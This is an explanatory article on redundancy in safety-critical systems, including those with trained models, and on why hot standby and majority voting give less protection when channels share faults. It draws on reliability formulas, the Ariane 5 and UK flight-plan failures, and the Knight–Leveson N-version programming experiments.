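# Redundancy in safety-critical machine learning systems: hot standby and majority voting when failures are not independent

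## What do hot standby and majority voting assume?

Redundancy means building more units than a function needs, so that the function continues if one fails. Designers of aircraft controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection use it. Each unit, together with its own hardware, software and inputs, is called a channel. In hot standby, one channel does the work while a spare runs alongside it, ready to take over. In majority voting, several channels do the work at once, and the system acts on the output that more than half of them give.

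Engineers developed hot standby and majority voting when they mainly worried about broken parts. They now apply both to channels that contain trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to example data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The calculated benefit of a spare or a vote depends on the channels failing independently, but channels that run software, trained or written, often do not. When channels share errors, the spare or the vote gives less protection than calculated.

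### A spare that is already running

In a hot standby, both channels receive the inputs and keep their internal state up to date, but only the active one controls the brakes, the signal or the valve. A monitor watches the active channel, for example by waiting for a regular "alive" signal, checking the outputs against plausible limits, or running self-tests. When the monitor finds a failure, it disconnects the active channel and connects the spare, which is called failover.

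*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, divides fault handling into four steps. The system has to locate the fault and identify its type, exclude the faulty component from the service, switch in the spare or reassign the work to the surviving components, and update its records to match the new configuration. Repair comes afterwards and needs someone from outside the system.

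A hot standby is kept running, unlike a spare that is switched off. NASA describes spacecraft computers with unpowered spares, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's experimental self-repairing computer STAR. In these computers, a spare replaces a unit once the system has found a permanent fault in it, but the spare has to start up before it can work. Two memories running side by side avoid this delay. The computer reads from one until that memory produces an error, then switches instantly to the other. Work stops only if both fail at the same storage location at the same time.

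Hot standby depends on the monitor. Detection coverage, a concept that Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced into reliability modelling, is the probability that a failure of the active channel is detected and that the failover then works. If the monitor misses one failure in ten, the pair will fail at least a tenth as often as a single channel would, however good the spare is. Standby works best when the active channel fails by going silent, because that is easy to detect. It is much harder to detect a channel that keeps running and outputs a plausible wrong number, because the monitor would need some estimate of the right number to recognise the error.

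### Three channels and a voter

Voting, unlike failover, which tolerates a component that crashes, is meant for a component that keeps running but returns a wrong answer. arc42's *N-Version Redundancy and Voting*, a short entry in a guide for software architects, makes the same distinction.

Majority voting usually uses three channels that receive the same input and each compute a result. A separate component, the voter, compares the results. If all three agree, it passes the result on. If one differs, it passes on the result of the other two and should raise an alert. If all three differ, the voter has to report an error or command a safe state, which the system can enter without causing harm, such as a stopped train. A single wrong result causes no interruption because nobody needs to diagnose the odd channel before the voter sends the right output.

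Majority voting uses three modules because, as lecture notes from Florida State University explain, a disagreement between two shows that something is wrong but not which module is at fault. A third module identifies the faulty one, provided that only one has failed. If two fail in the same way, they outvote the correct one.

Two channels can still be enough where stopping is safe. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes the fail-safe pair common in shutdown systems, where any disagreement triggers the safe action. Such a pair is dangerous only when both channels are faulty, and Bishop calculates that this risk can be as little as a third of the risk that a voting triple fails to mask its faults. But the pair also causes unwanted stops. If each channel were independently wrong 1% of the time, the two would disagree about 2% of the time. Some unwanted stops may be acceptable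 for a reactor or a train, but an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight.

Every output passes through the voter, so a defect there can spoil all of them, and arc42 therefore calls for a simple, separately verified voter. Correct channels may also differ slightly through rounding or timing, so the voter needs a tolerance band within which it treats two numbers as the same. Voting masks the failure of a channel, but Avižienis, Laprie and Randell point out that simple masking also conceals a gradual loss of redundancy. A three-channel system with one failed channel still produces correct outputs until a second one fails. Practical designs therefore detect and record the failures they mask.

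### The two-out-of-three calculation

In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended checking a computation by giving it to "separate and independent computers", who at that time were people. He thought the check was stronger if they used different methods. The first electronic machines of the 1940s and 1950s had unreliable components, so their builders routinely duplicated or triplicated parts.

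The theory came from John von Neumann, in lectures he gave in January 1952 and published in 1956. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and taking the majority result as true.

Let q be the probability that one channel fails on a given occasion. Suppose that the channels fail independently and that the voter is perfect. The vote can go wrong in two ways:

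- Exactly two channels fail. There are three ways to choose the pair, and each has probability q × q × (1 − q), which makes 3q²(1 − q).
- All three fail, with probability q³.

The sum is 3q² − 3q³ + q³, or **3q² − 2q³**.

For q = 0.01, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about one failure in 3,400 occasions, compared with one in 100 for a single channel.

| Failure probability of one channel (q) | Failure probability of the vote (3q² − 2q³) |
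|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |

The gain is largest where the channels are already good, because the leading term, 3q², is a square. It shrinks as q grows and vanishes at one half. Above one half, voting fails more often than a single channel, because channels that are usually wrong outvote the occasional correct one. Dividing 3q² − 2q³ > q by q and rearranging gives (2q − 1)(q − 1) < 0, which holds for every q between one half and one.

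The formula gives the chance that at least two channels fail. If each channel can answer only yes or no, this is also the chance of a wrong output, because two wrong channels must give the same answer. When more than two answers are possible, the wrong channels may give different answers, leaving the voter without a majority.

Von Neumann also allowed for a voter that errs with probability ε. The result after the vote is then wrong with probability at most ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³). If ε reaches one sixth, repeated triplication no longer helps, and the probability of a wrong output approaches one half.

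Ten years later, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) presented the idea as an engineering proposal in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. They wanted a computer for space and military use with a 95% chance of running for about a hundred hours without repair, which was roughly the average time to failure of computers at the time. Under the usual assumption of a constant failure rate, a single computer has only a 37% chance of running that long. Triplicating the whole machine and voting on the final outputs lowers that chance to about 31%, because each copy is more likely than not to fail during so long a run.

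They addressed this by voting inside the computer. They divided it into modules small enough that each had only a small chance of failing, triplicated each module, and placed voters between the modules. With perfect voters, 60 modules reach the 95% target. With voters that fail once in a thousand, it takes 67 modules, and the highest attainable reliability is 98.8%, with 1,000 modules and about six times the equipment of the original computer. Beyond 1,000 modules, failures of the extra voters reduce reliability more than the finer division increases it. They also triplicated the voters so that a single broken voter would not stop the computer.

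Their paper lists independence as a numbered assumption, which was reasonable for a study of permanent component failures. Before doing his calculations, von Neumann described an alternative in which malfunctions depend on the state of the network and on each other. He called it "a good deal more realistic", but used the simpler assumption anyway. Without independence, and without the condition that all three lines should carry the same signal, the only upper bound he could put on the error after a vote was ε + 3q, which is higher than the error of a single line. Later in the lectures, he had to shuffle the lines between voting stages because lines that branch from a common source are always right or wrong together.

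### Faults that every copy carries

A fault is a defect in a channel, and a failure is a wrong or missing output that the defect causes on some input. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place "error" between the two, meaning the part of the system's internal state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. They also distinguish active faults from dormant ones, which have not yet produced an error. A fault in a program can stay dormant for years until an input activates it.

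How well redundancy works depends on where the fault came from. A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown in one unit at an unpredictable time, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out memory cell. A systematic fault is a defect in the specification, code, data or training. It is present in every copy and takes effect whenever an input triggers it.

Three processors might each run a copy of a braking program that miscalculates braking distance on steep descents. If a chip in one processor breaks, the other two still compute the correct distance and outvote it. On a steep descent, however, all three compute the same wrong distance, so the voter detects no disagreement and raises no alarm. A hot standby running the same program doesn't help either, because even if a monitor catches the failure, the spare takes over and computes the same wrong distance.

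Copies of a trained model behave in the same way. Suppose a model for detecting people on the track was trained on pictures with hardly any snow, and it misses a person in a white coat. Three copies of the model have the same parameters, so given the same image, all three will normally miss that person. Separate cameras might help a little, since a slightly different view could lead one copy to the right answer, but all three copies would still have the same weakness and be looking at the same snow.

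For a chip, q is the probability of a physical failure, and it is at least plausible that chips fail independently. A program without a random element either fails on a given input or does not, so its q is instead the share of inputs on which it fails, weighted by how often they occur in use. The only randomness is in which input arrives, so identical channels that receive the same input fail together. If the fault affects one input in a hundred, all three copies fail on that input, and the formula's 0.0003 does not apply.

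Engineers use two overlapping terms for channels or programs failing together. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one cause, such as a shared program, a shared power supply or a flooded equipment room. A coincident failure is the failure of two or more versions on the same input, whatever the cause, where a version is one of several programs or trained models built to do the same task. Two versions can contain different mistakes and still fail on the same difficult input.

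The obvious remedy is to use different programs instead of copies. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis described N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a voter compares the results. This applied Lardner's idea of "different methods" to software. Bishop lists railway interlockings, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the systems that came to use diverse software. N-version machine learning uses trained models in the same arrangement, and the models may also receive different inputs.

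Bishop distinguishes two beliefs about separately developed versions. The weaker is that separate development leads to different faults and so makes coincident failures less likely. The stronger is that the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. An engineer can multiply the versions' failure probabilities only if the stronger belief is true. In that case, two versions that each fail on one input in a hundred would fail together on one in ten thousand. The two-out-of-three formula assumes independence because its q² is this product.

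Having separate teams write the versions does not guarantee that they fail independently, because the teams work from the same specification. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues note that a system can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what it was supposed to do. Versions that faithfully follow a mistaken specification will all be wrong on the same inputs. Error correlation is the degree to which versions fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts. If each channel fails once in a hundred times, a two-out-of-three vote fails about three times in ten thousand if failures are independent, and once in a hundred if the channels are perfect copies with a shared fault. Versions that share some of their errors will usually have a failure rate between those two figures, which the designer has to determine.

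## When does a hot standby fail with the unit it backs up?

A hot standby fails with the active channel when both carry the same fault and both receive the input that triggers it. Two official investigations have reconstructed such failures, one in a rocket in 1996 and one in a flight-plan processor in 2023. In both cases the software detected an error and shut itself down, the kind of failure a standby normally handles best.

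### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Inquiry Board's report, traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems. These units measured the rocket's attitude and movement for the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. They had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on hot standby, and the main computer monitored them and could switch between them.

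Both units ran a routine for aligning their instruments before launch. The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

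The board's chain of events, timed from the ignition command for the main engine, runs as follows:

1. At 36.7 seconds the conversion failed in the standby unit, and its processor shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, the same conversion failed in the active unit, which also shut down.
3. The main computer could not switch, because the standby had already stopped. The active unit had sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, and the main computer treated it as flight data.
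4. Using those numbers, the main computer swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. At about 39 seconds the rocket, by then at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, began to disintegrate, and its self-destruct system fired.

The standby failed before the unit it was backing up. A hot standby processes live inputs continuously, so it receives a fatal input when the active unit does, and either may process it first.

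The developers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80%, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. According to the board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

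The board blamed the loss of the rocket on both the failed conversion and the specification, which required the processor to stop after any exception (an error condition that interrupts a program when it cannot carry out an instruction). A stopped unit could not restart in flight, because the attitude is too difficult to recalculate. The board attributed the stopping rule to a "culture within the Ariane programme of only addressing random hardware failures". The rule makes sense when a chip breaks, because the chip in the other unit probably still works. But when the fault was in the software, the rule shut down what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The rule rested on the view that software is correct until shown to be at fault, but the board preferred to presume it faulty until shown to be correct.

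The inquiry into Ariane 5 flight 501 also recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate. This would probably have saved the flight, since the number that overflowed was not used for steering. It is less clearly right as a general rule, because a unit that keeps running after an error may send a plausible wrong value, and nothing would then trigger the main computer to switch to the standby.

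### The UK flight-plan failure of 2023

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the United Kingdom, uses a system called FPRSA-R to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it on towards the controllers' screens. The system has two machines, called "primary" and "backup" in NATS's preliminary report on the failure (2023) and "primary" and "secondary" in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The machines stood in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software.

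At 08:32 on 28 August 2023 the primary received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had routinely added extra waypoints to it. According to the panel, the software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

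The software had now produced a route in which the flight left the United Kingdom long before entering it. The software raised a critical exception, and the primary disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that no corrupt data would reach a controller. The secondary took over at once, received the same plan, repeated the same search and went into maintenance mode too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

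Restarting FPRSA-R did not help because the message switch that feeds it deletes a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R has finished processing it. The switch therefore sent the same plan again at every reconnection, and FPRSA-R stopped again. A restart can clear a temporary hardware error, but this fault and its trigger both remained after each restart. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Until then, staff typed in plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. Nobody reported a safety incident, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

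In its final report, NATS maintains that the primary "had not failed, but had acted as programmed". But both machines failed by the usual definition, which counts a missing output as a failure. NATS's reason for the shutdown was that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that a wrong plan on a controller's screen is more dangerous than a missing one. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel heard this argument at length and still concluded that the design should have set aside the plan that caused the problem.

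Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, conceded to the panel that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the secondary from receiving data that had already stopped the primary. This rule suits a system that handles separate messages, because the system can hold back one message and process the rest. It would not have helped Ariane 5, where the standby had processed the input that caused the failure before anyone could withhold it.

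Before that morning, FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both machines. NATS inferred in its preliminary report that no airline had ever filed a plan with these characteristics, but later tests weakened that inference. The panel explained in a July 2024 addendum that the original 2018 software had a separate check, which would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the others. The supplier substantially rewrote the software in 2021 without that check. The 15 million plans therefore span both versions, and the earlier one could have handled a similar plan without stopping.

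Both companies told the panel that the secondary was mainly meant to guard against hardware failures in the primary and failed connections to other systems. Separate rooms and power supplies were the right precautions for that purpose. How much such a standby helps overall depends on how many of the primary's failures are of these kinds.

### How much a standby gains

The effect of shared failures takes three numbers to calculate. Let q be the probability that a channel fails on a given occasion, c the detection coverage, and β (beta) the share of the active channel's failures whose cause also disables the standby. The system fails in two ways:

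- The active channel fails, and either the monitor misses it or the switch does not work. The probability is q(1 − c).
- The active channel fails and the switch works, but the standby is down as well. With probability β the shared cause has disabled it. Otherwise, with probability 1 − β, it may still fail independently with probability q. Together this makes qc(β + (1 − β)q).

The sum is **q[(1 − c) + c(β + (1 − β)q)]**. This is slightly too high, because shared causes already account for part of the standby's own q, but the difference is negligible when q is small.

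For q = 0.001, a single channel fails 1,000 times in a million occasions. The pair does as follows:

| Detection coverage (c) | Shared failures (β) | System failures per million occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 146 |

With perfect detection and no shared failures, the standby makes the system a thousand times more reliable. If one failure in twenty is shared, the improvement drops to about twentyfold, and shared causes account for about 98% of the remaining failures. If all failures are shared, the standby does not improve reliability.

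However reliable each channel is, a standby can reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, where β is the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the standby. If each channel fails with probability q = 0.0001, adding a standby makes failure ten thousand times less likely when β = 0, but only about twenty times less likely when β = 0.05. Imperfect detection also limits the improvement, to a factor of 1/(1 − c), where c is the fraction of failures detected.

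The formula is equivalent to q[1 − c(1 − β)(1 − q)]. When q is small, the standby successfully takes over in about c(1 − β) of the active channel's failures, or roughly 86% for c = 0.9 and β = 0.05.

A single β averages over very different kinds of failure. A broken gyroscope in one Ariane unit would not have affected the other unit, so β was close to 0 for that failure. For the failed conversion, β was 1, which reduces the formula to q for any value of c. Safety standards provide procedures for choosing β for a whole system, but a β based only on hardware doesn't indicate how often the shared software will fail.

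### Trained models fail without stopping

Ariane's processors stopped because a number did not fit its format, and FPRSA-R stopped because an exit came before an entry. In both cases, the stop made the failure visible. A trained model usually gives no such sign. A typical neural network runs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input, so it returns an answer for a strange image as promptly as for a familiar one. If it misses a person on the track, it reports an empty track, the same output it gives when the track is clear. It may also give the wrong answer a high confidence score, since the same calculation produces both.

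A monitor that reacts only to a crash, a timeout or an impossible value therefore does not detect these errors, so c is close to 0 for them. Raising c would not be enough, because β is close to 1 when the standby is a copy of the same model.

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic for other businesses, included both loud and silent failures. On 18 November 2025, its network began returning errors for many websites. Cloudflare traced the problem to its Bot Management module, in which a trained model scores every request so that customers can control which bots reach their sites. The model depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses. A changed database permission caused duplicate entries in that file and doubled its size. Chief executive Matthew Prince explains in the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), that the enlarged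 file was sent to every machine in the network and exceeded a limit in their software, which then failed. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports the same cause. Having many machines did not protect Cloudflare, because they all received the same file.

Some of the network still ran an older version of the traffic-handling software. Stas in Ops (2025), a personal blog that summarises Prince's account, reports that this version did not crash but gave every request a bot score of 0. A constant score is useless for telling bots from people, but a monitor that detects only crashes would have missed this failure while catching the newer version's. The defect was in the data supplied to the model, not in what the model had learned, so the case is closer to Ariane 5 than to a recognition error, but it shows that one cause can produce a crash in one version and a silent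 wrong output in another.

An identical standby still helps when hardware fails. If a processor breaks, a power supply fails or a cable comes loose, the active channel stops producing output and the standby can take over with the same model. The standby helps less reliably with transient bit errors, in which radiation or electrical noise flips a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It holds an uncorrupted copy, but a flipped bit in the active model's parameters may change its answers without stopping it, so the system needs a way to detect the error, such as error-correcting memory, a regular checksum over the parameters, or a comparison of the two channels' outputs. Comparison works here because the error affects only one copy, whereas both copies would share an error learned in training.

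Suppose a perception computer fails on 1,000 of every million occasions, 100 times because the hardware stops and 900 times because the model is silently wrong. An identical standby with perfect failover prevents nearly all of the 100 hardware failures but none of the 900 model errors. The system still fails about 900 times per million, so the second computer reduces failures by about 10%.

### Other triggers for failover

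Designers can add a trigger that does not depend on a crash, such as an out-of-distribution detector. This program estimates how far an input lies from the model's training data and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. It can catch a camera covered in mud or a kind of weather missing from the training pictures. But models also make mistakes on inputs that look normal, and the detector is not designed to flag those. Many detectors also work from the model's internal values. If those values are nearly the same for a person in a white coat as for bare snow, the detector is likely to miss the person too.

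False alarms also limit how useful a detector is. Suppose a detector catches half of the 900 silent errors in the example and wrongly rejects 1% of the inputs that the system would have handled correctly. Over a million occasions, it stops 450 errors and raises nearly 10,000 false alarms, about 22 for every error caught. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces the false alarms but lets more errors through.

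Even the 450 correct alarms don't help if they switch control to an identical model. The detector helps only if the system then enters a safe state or hands control to something that works differently, such as a backup of another design, simple rules or a person.

People can also serve as a shared backup. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee first. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on.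 The cars sent these requests as designed, but one power cut triggered many of them at once. NATS had the same problem with its seven manual terminals, which were enough for the few flight plans that the software normally rejected but far too few when it stopped processing any.

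## Do separately written programs fail independently?

The two flight-plan processors at NATS ran the same program, so the same flight plan stopped both. Separately written programs, as in N-version programming, avoid this as long as their programmers make different mistakes. In 1986, the American computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the first large test of whether such programs fail independently. Researchers repeated it in 2026 with AI coding agents as the programmers.

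### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students write the decision program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points of simulated radar data, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they began.

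Nine programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and they sent their questions by electronic mail so that nobody could accidentally give hints in conversation. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

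Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and if such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them take about twenty years.

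Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures in the million. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
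| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate to calculate how many coincident failures to expect if the programs failed independently. If P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given input and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does, then the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this gives about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the number they observed. Their test statistic, the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation of the count, was 100.51. If the programs failed independently, it would exceed 2.33 in only one experiment in a hundred.

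Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Another Virginia program failed only 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71 of those inputs.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision and gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This omission made one program fail on 231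 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. The cosine mistake caused far fewer joint failures. Each affected program failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but more than one failed together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence does not hold for this problem, and allowed that other problems might turn out differently. Bishop gives one reason to think that this problem was a hard test of independence. Its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any of its inputs is true. An error in one condition therefore affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. Suppose that two programs contain unrelated internal errors with probabilities a and b, and that the other conditions are all false on a share P₀ of inputs. The programs then fail visibly with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and both fail together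 with probability abP₀. Independence would predict abP₀², so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as frequent as predicted. If P₀ is one tenth, the programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, even though their internal errors are unrelated. Bishop calls this effect error masking and thinks it could raise coincident failures in the launch interceptor programs by a factor of ten to a hundred.

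### The dispute over the development process

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that N-version programming's rigorous rules for isolating the teams, for communication and for testing would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

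Knight and Leveson answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes each one. They mainly argue that a voter compares outputs, so counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail together. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA publications gave no failure rates or statistical test of independence, so they could not contradict the 1986 result.

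Knight and Leveson compared the quality of their programs with that of programs from an earlier UCLA experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007 in their experiment and 0.27 in the UCLA one, though they acknowledged that the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for difficulty. They also argued that the newer UCLA process left teams less room to differ, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, while their own six-page specification gave only the requirements.

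One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also objected to the scoring. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, but a voter passes on a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no result when one is needed. That is right for an interceptor or an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction matters for a train, which can stop safely when there is no result.

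The reply settles the statistical question, because nobody had shown independence under the stricter process, but it leaves open whether a stricter process reduces the number of shared faults. Later evidence on that point favours the critics. Bishop reports a 1993 flight-control experiment by Lyu and He that used a refined form of the UCLA process. After the first acceptance test, seven of twelve programs were free of known faults, and on average a set of three failed about a thirteenth as often as a single program. After the second test, eleven were fault-free. Better development left fewer faults to share, but Bishop notes that the remaining dependence still limited the gain from voting.

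### Twenty aerospace programs

The launch interceptor programs were only a few hundred lines each, and error masking may have exaggerated their correlation. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA experiment, begun in 1985, on twenty programs that sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified. Each program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four faces of a half-octahedron, and must keep doing so after some of the sensors break. The calculation is mostly arithmetic, with little scope for masking. After two rounds of testing, the programs ran on more than 900,000 further cases.

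These programs did not fail independently either. Knight and Leveson note that John Kelly, one of their critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

The size of the gain from voting is less clear. Bishop puts the average failure rate of a set of three programs at a quarter of a single program's. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for three, imply a thirtyfold gain. The average may be unreliable because two programs dominate it. Walker and Caglayan (1991) report in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* that those two each failed more than 40,000 times, while each of the others failed fewer than 1,000 times. The gain also depended heavily on which programs were combined. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of the possible sets of three masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about a tenth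 improved on a single program by 20% or less.

Walker and Caglayan also traced why the programs failed together. To find a broken sensor, a program makes six comparisons between pairs of faces and checks which are out of tolerance. Five teams mishandled the case in which four comparisons are out of tolerance at once, because they shared the same false belief about which combinations could occur. The resulting faults looked different in the code. Two programs marked the whole instrument as failed, two did not find the faulty sensor, and the fifth went wrong in only three of the fifteen possible combinations.

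Shared misconceptions explained the correlated failures of 14 pairs of programs. Another 17 pairs failed together because of errors that did not come from a shared misconception. Several of these errors caused failures when the sensors were badly misaligned or the tolerance was very small, so the same difficult inputs exposed different weaknesses. Walker and Caglayan also found that spreading the work over several sites did not significantly reduce the number of related errors.

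Seventeen years later, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong programmed the same instrument in a different programming language, working from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared the two projects in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* and found some of the same mistakes in both. For example, eleven teams in the NASA project and four in Hong Kong forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits.

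Acceptance testing removed most such faults. On 100,000 further cases, 30 of the 34 programs never failed. Among the other four, two pairs failed on some of the same cases, and one poorly written program was in both pairs. In one pair, the programs failed 618 and 1,351 times. They failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected if failures were independent. In the other, they failed 2,760 and 1,351 times, and together 32 times, compared with about 37 expected. Cai and colleagues take the small number of joint failures as support for N-version programming. Because only four programs failed, the experiment shows the benefit of careful testing more clearly than it measures correlation.

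### Voting without independence

Three programs can be worth having even if their failures are correlated. Hatton (1997) argued this from Knight and Leveson's data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* The abstract, which also appears under the title *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that diverse channels in parallel are significantly better than even the best single program, and cost-effective in the long run where failure is expensive.

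In the 1986 data, majority voting reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million. A set of three, counted as failed when at least two of its programs fail, failed on average about 37 times in a million, as calculated from the table of coincident failures. This is a nineteenfold improvement. With independent failures, the rate would have been about 1.5 in a million (3 × 0.0007²), an improvement of nearly five hundredfold. A safety case that used the independence formula would therefore have understated the risk by a factor of about 25.

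Hatton's title raises a harder comparison, between three average programs and one good one. Eight of the 27 programs failed fewer than 37 times each, so each of them did better than the average vote. But all 27 had passed the acceptance test, and it took the million test cases to identify those eight. A vote offers some protection to a customer who cannot tell a good program from an average one.

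Money spent on two extra programs could instead be spent on improving the first. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Lui Sha's 2001 argument that, with a fixed budget, one reliable program is almost always the better choice. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) hold that the known experiments confirm that diverse software is more reliable "on average" than a single version. These positions are compatible, because Sha compares diverse software with a single program developed on the same total budget. The 1986 experiment does not test Sha's argument, because it did not include a single program developed with three times the effort.

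### Difficult inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, working with NASA, had meanwhile explained why separate development does not lead to independent failures. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagine a large population of programmers who could each have written the program. For each input x, **θ(x)** (theta) is the proportion of these programmers whose program would fail on x, which measures how difficult the input is. An ordinary input might have a θ of zero, while three points that form an angle of 180 degrees might have a θ well above zero.

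A program from a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x with probability θ(x). Its overall failure probability is E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

Now choose two programmers separately. On a given input x, their programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because neither choice affects the other. Averaged over the inputs, this is E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

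**P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)**

The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, two separately written programs therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent. This holds even if the programmers never talk to each other, use different textbooks and don't misread the specification in the same way.

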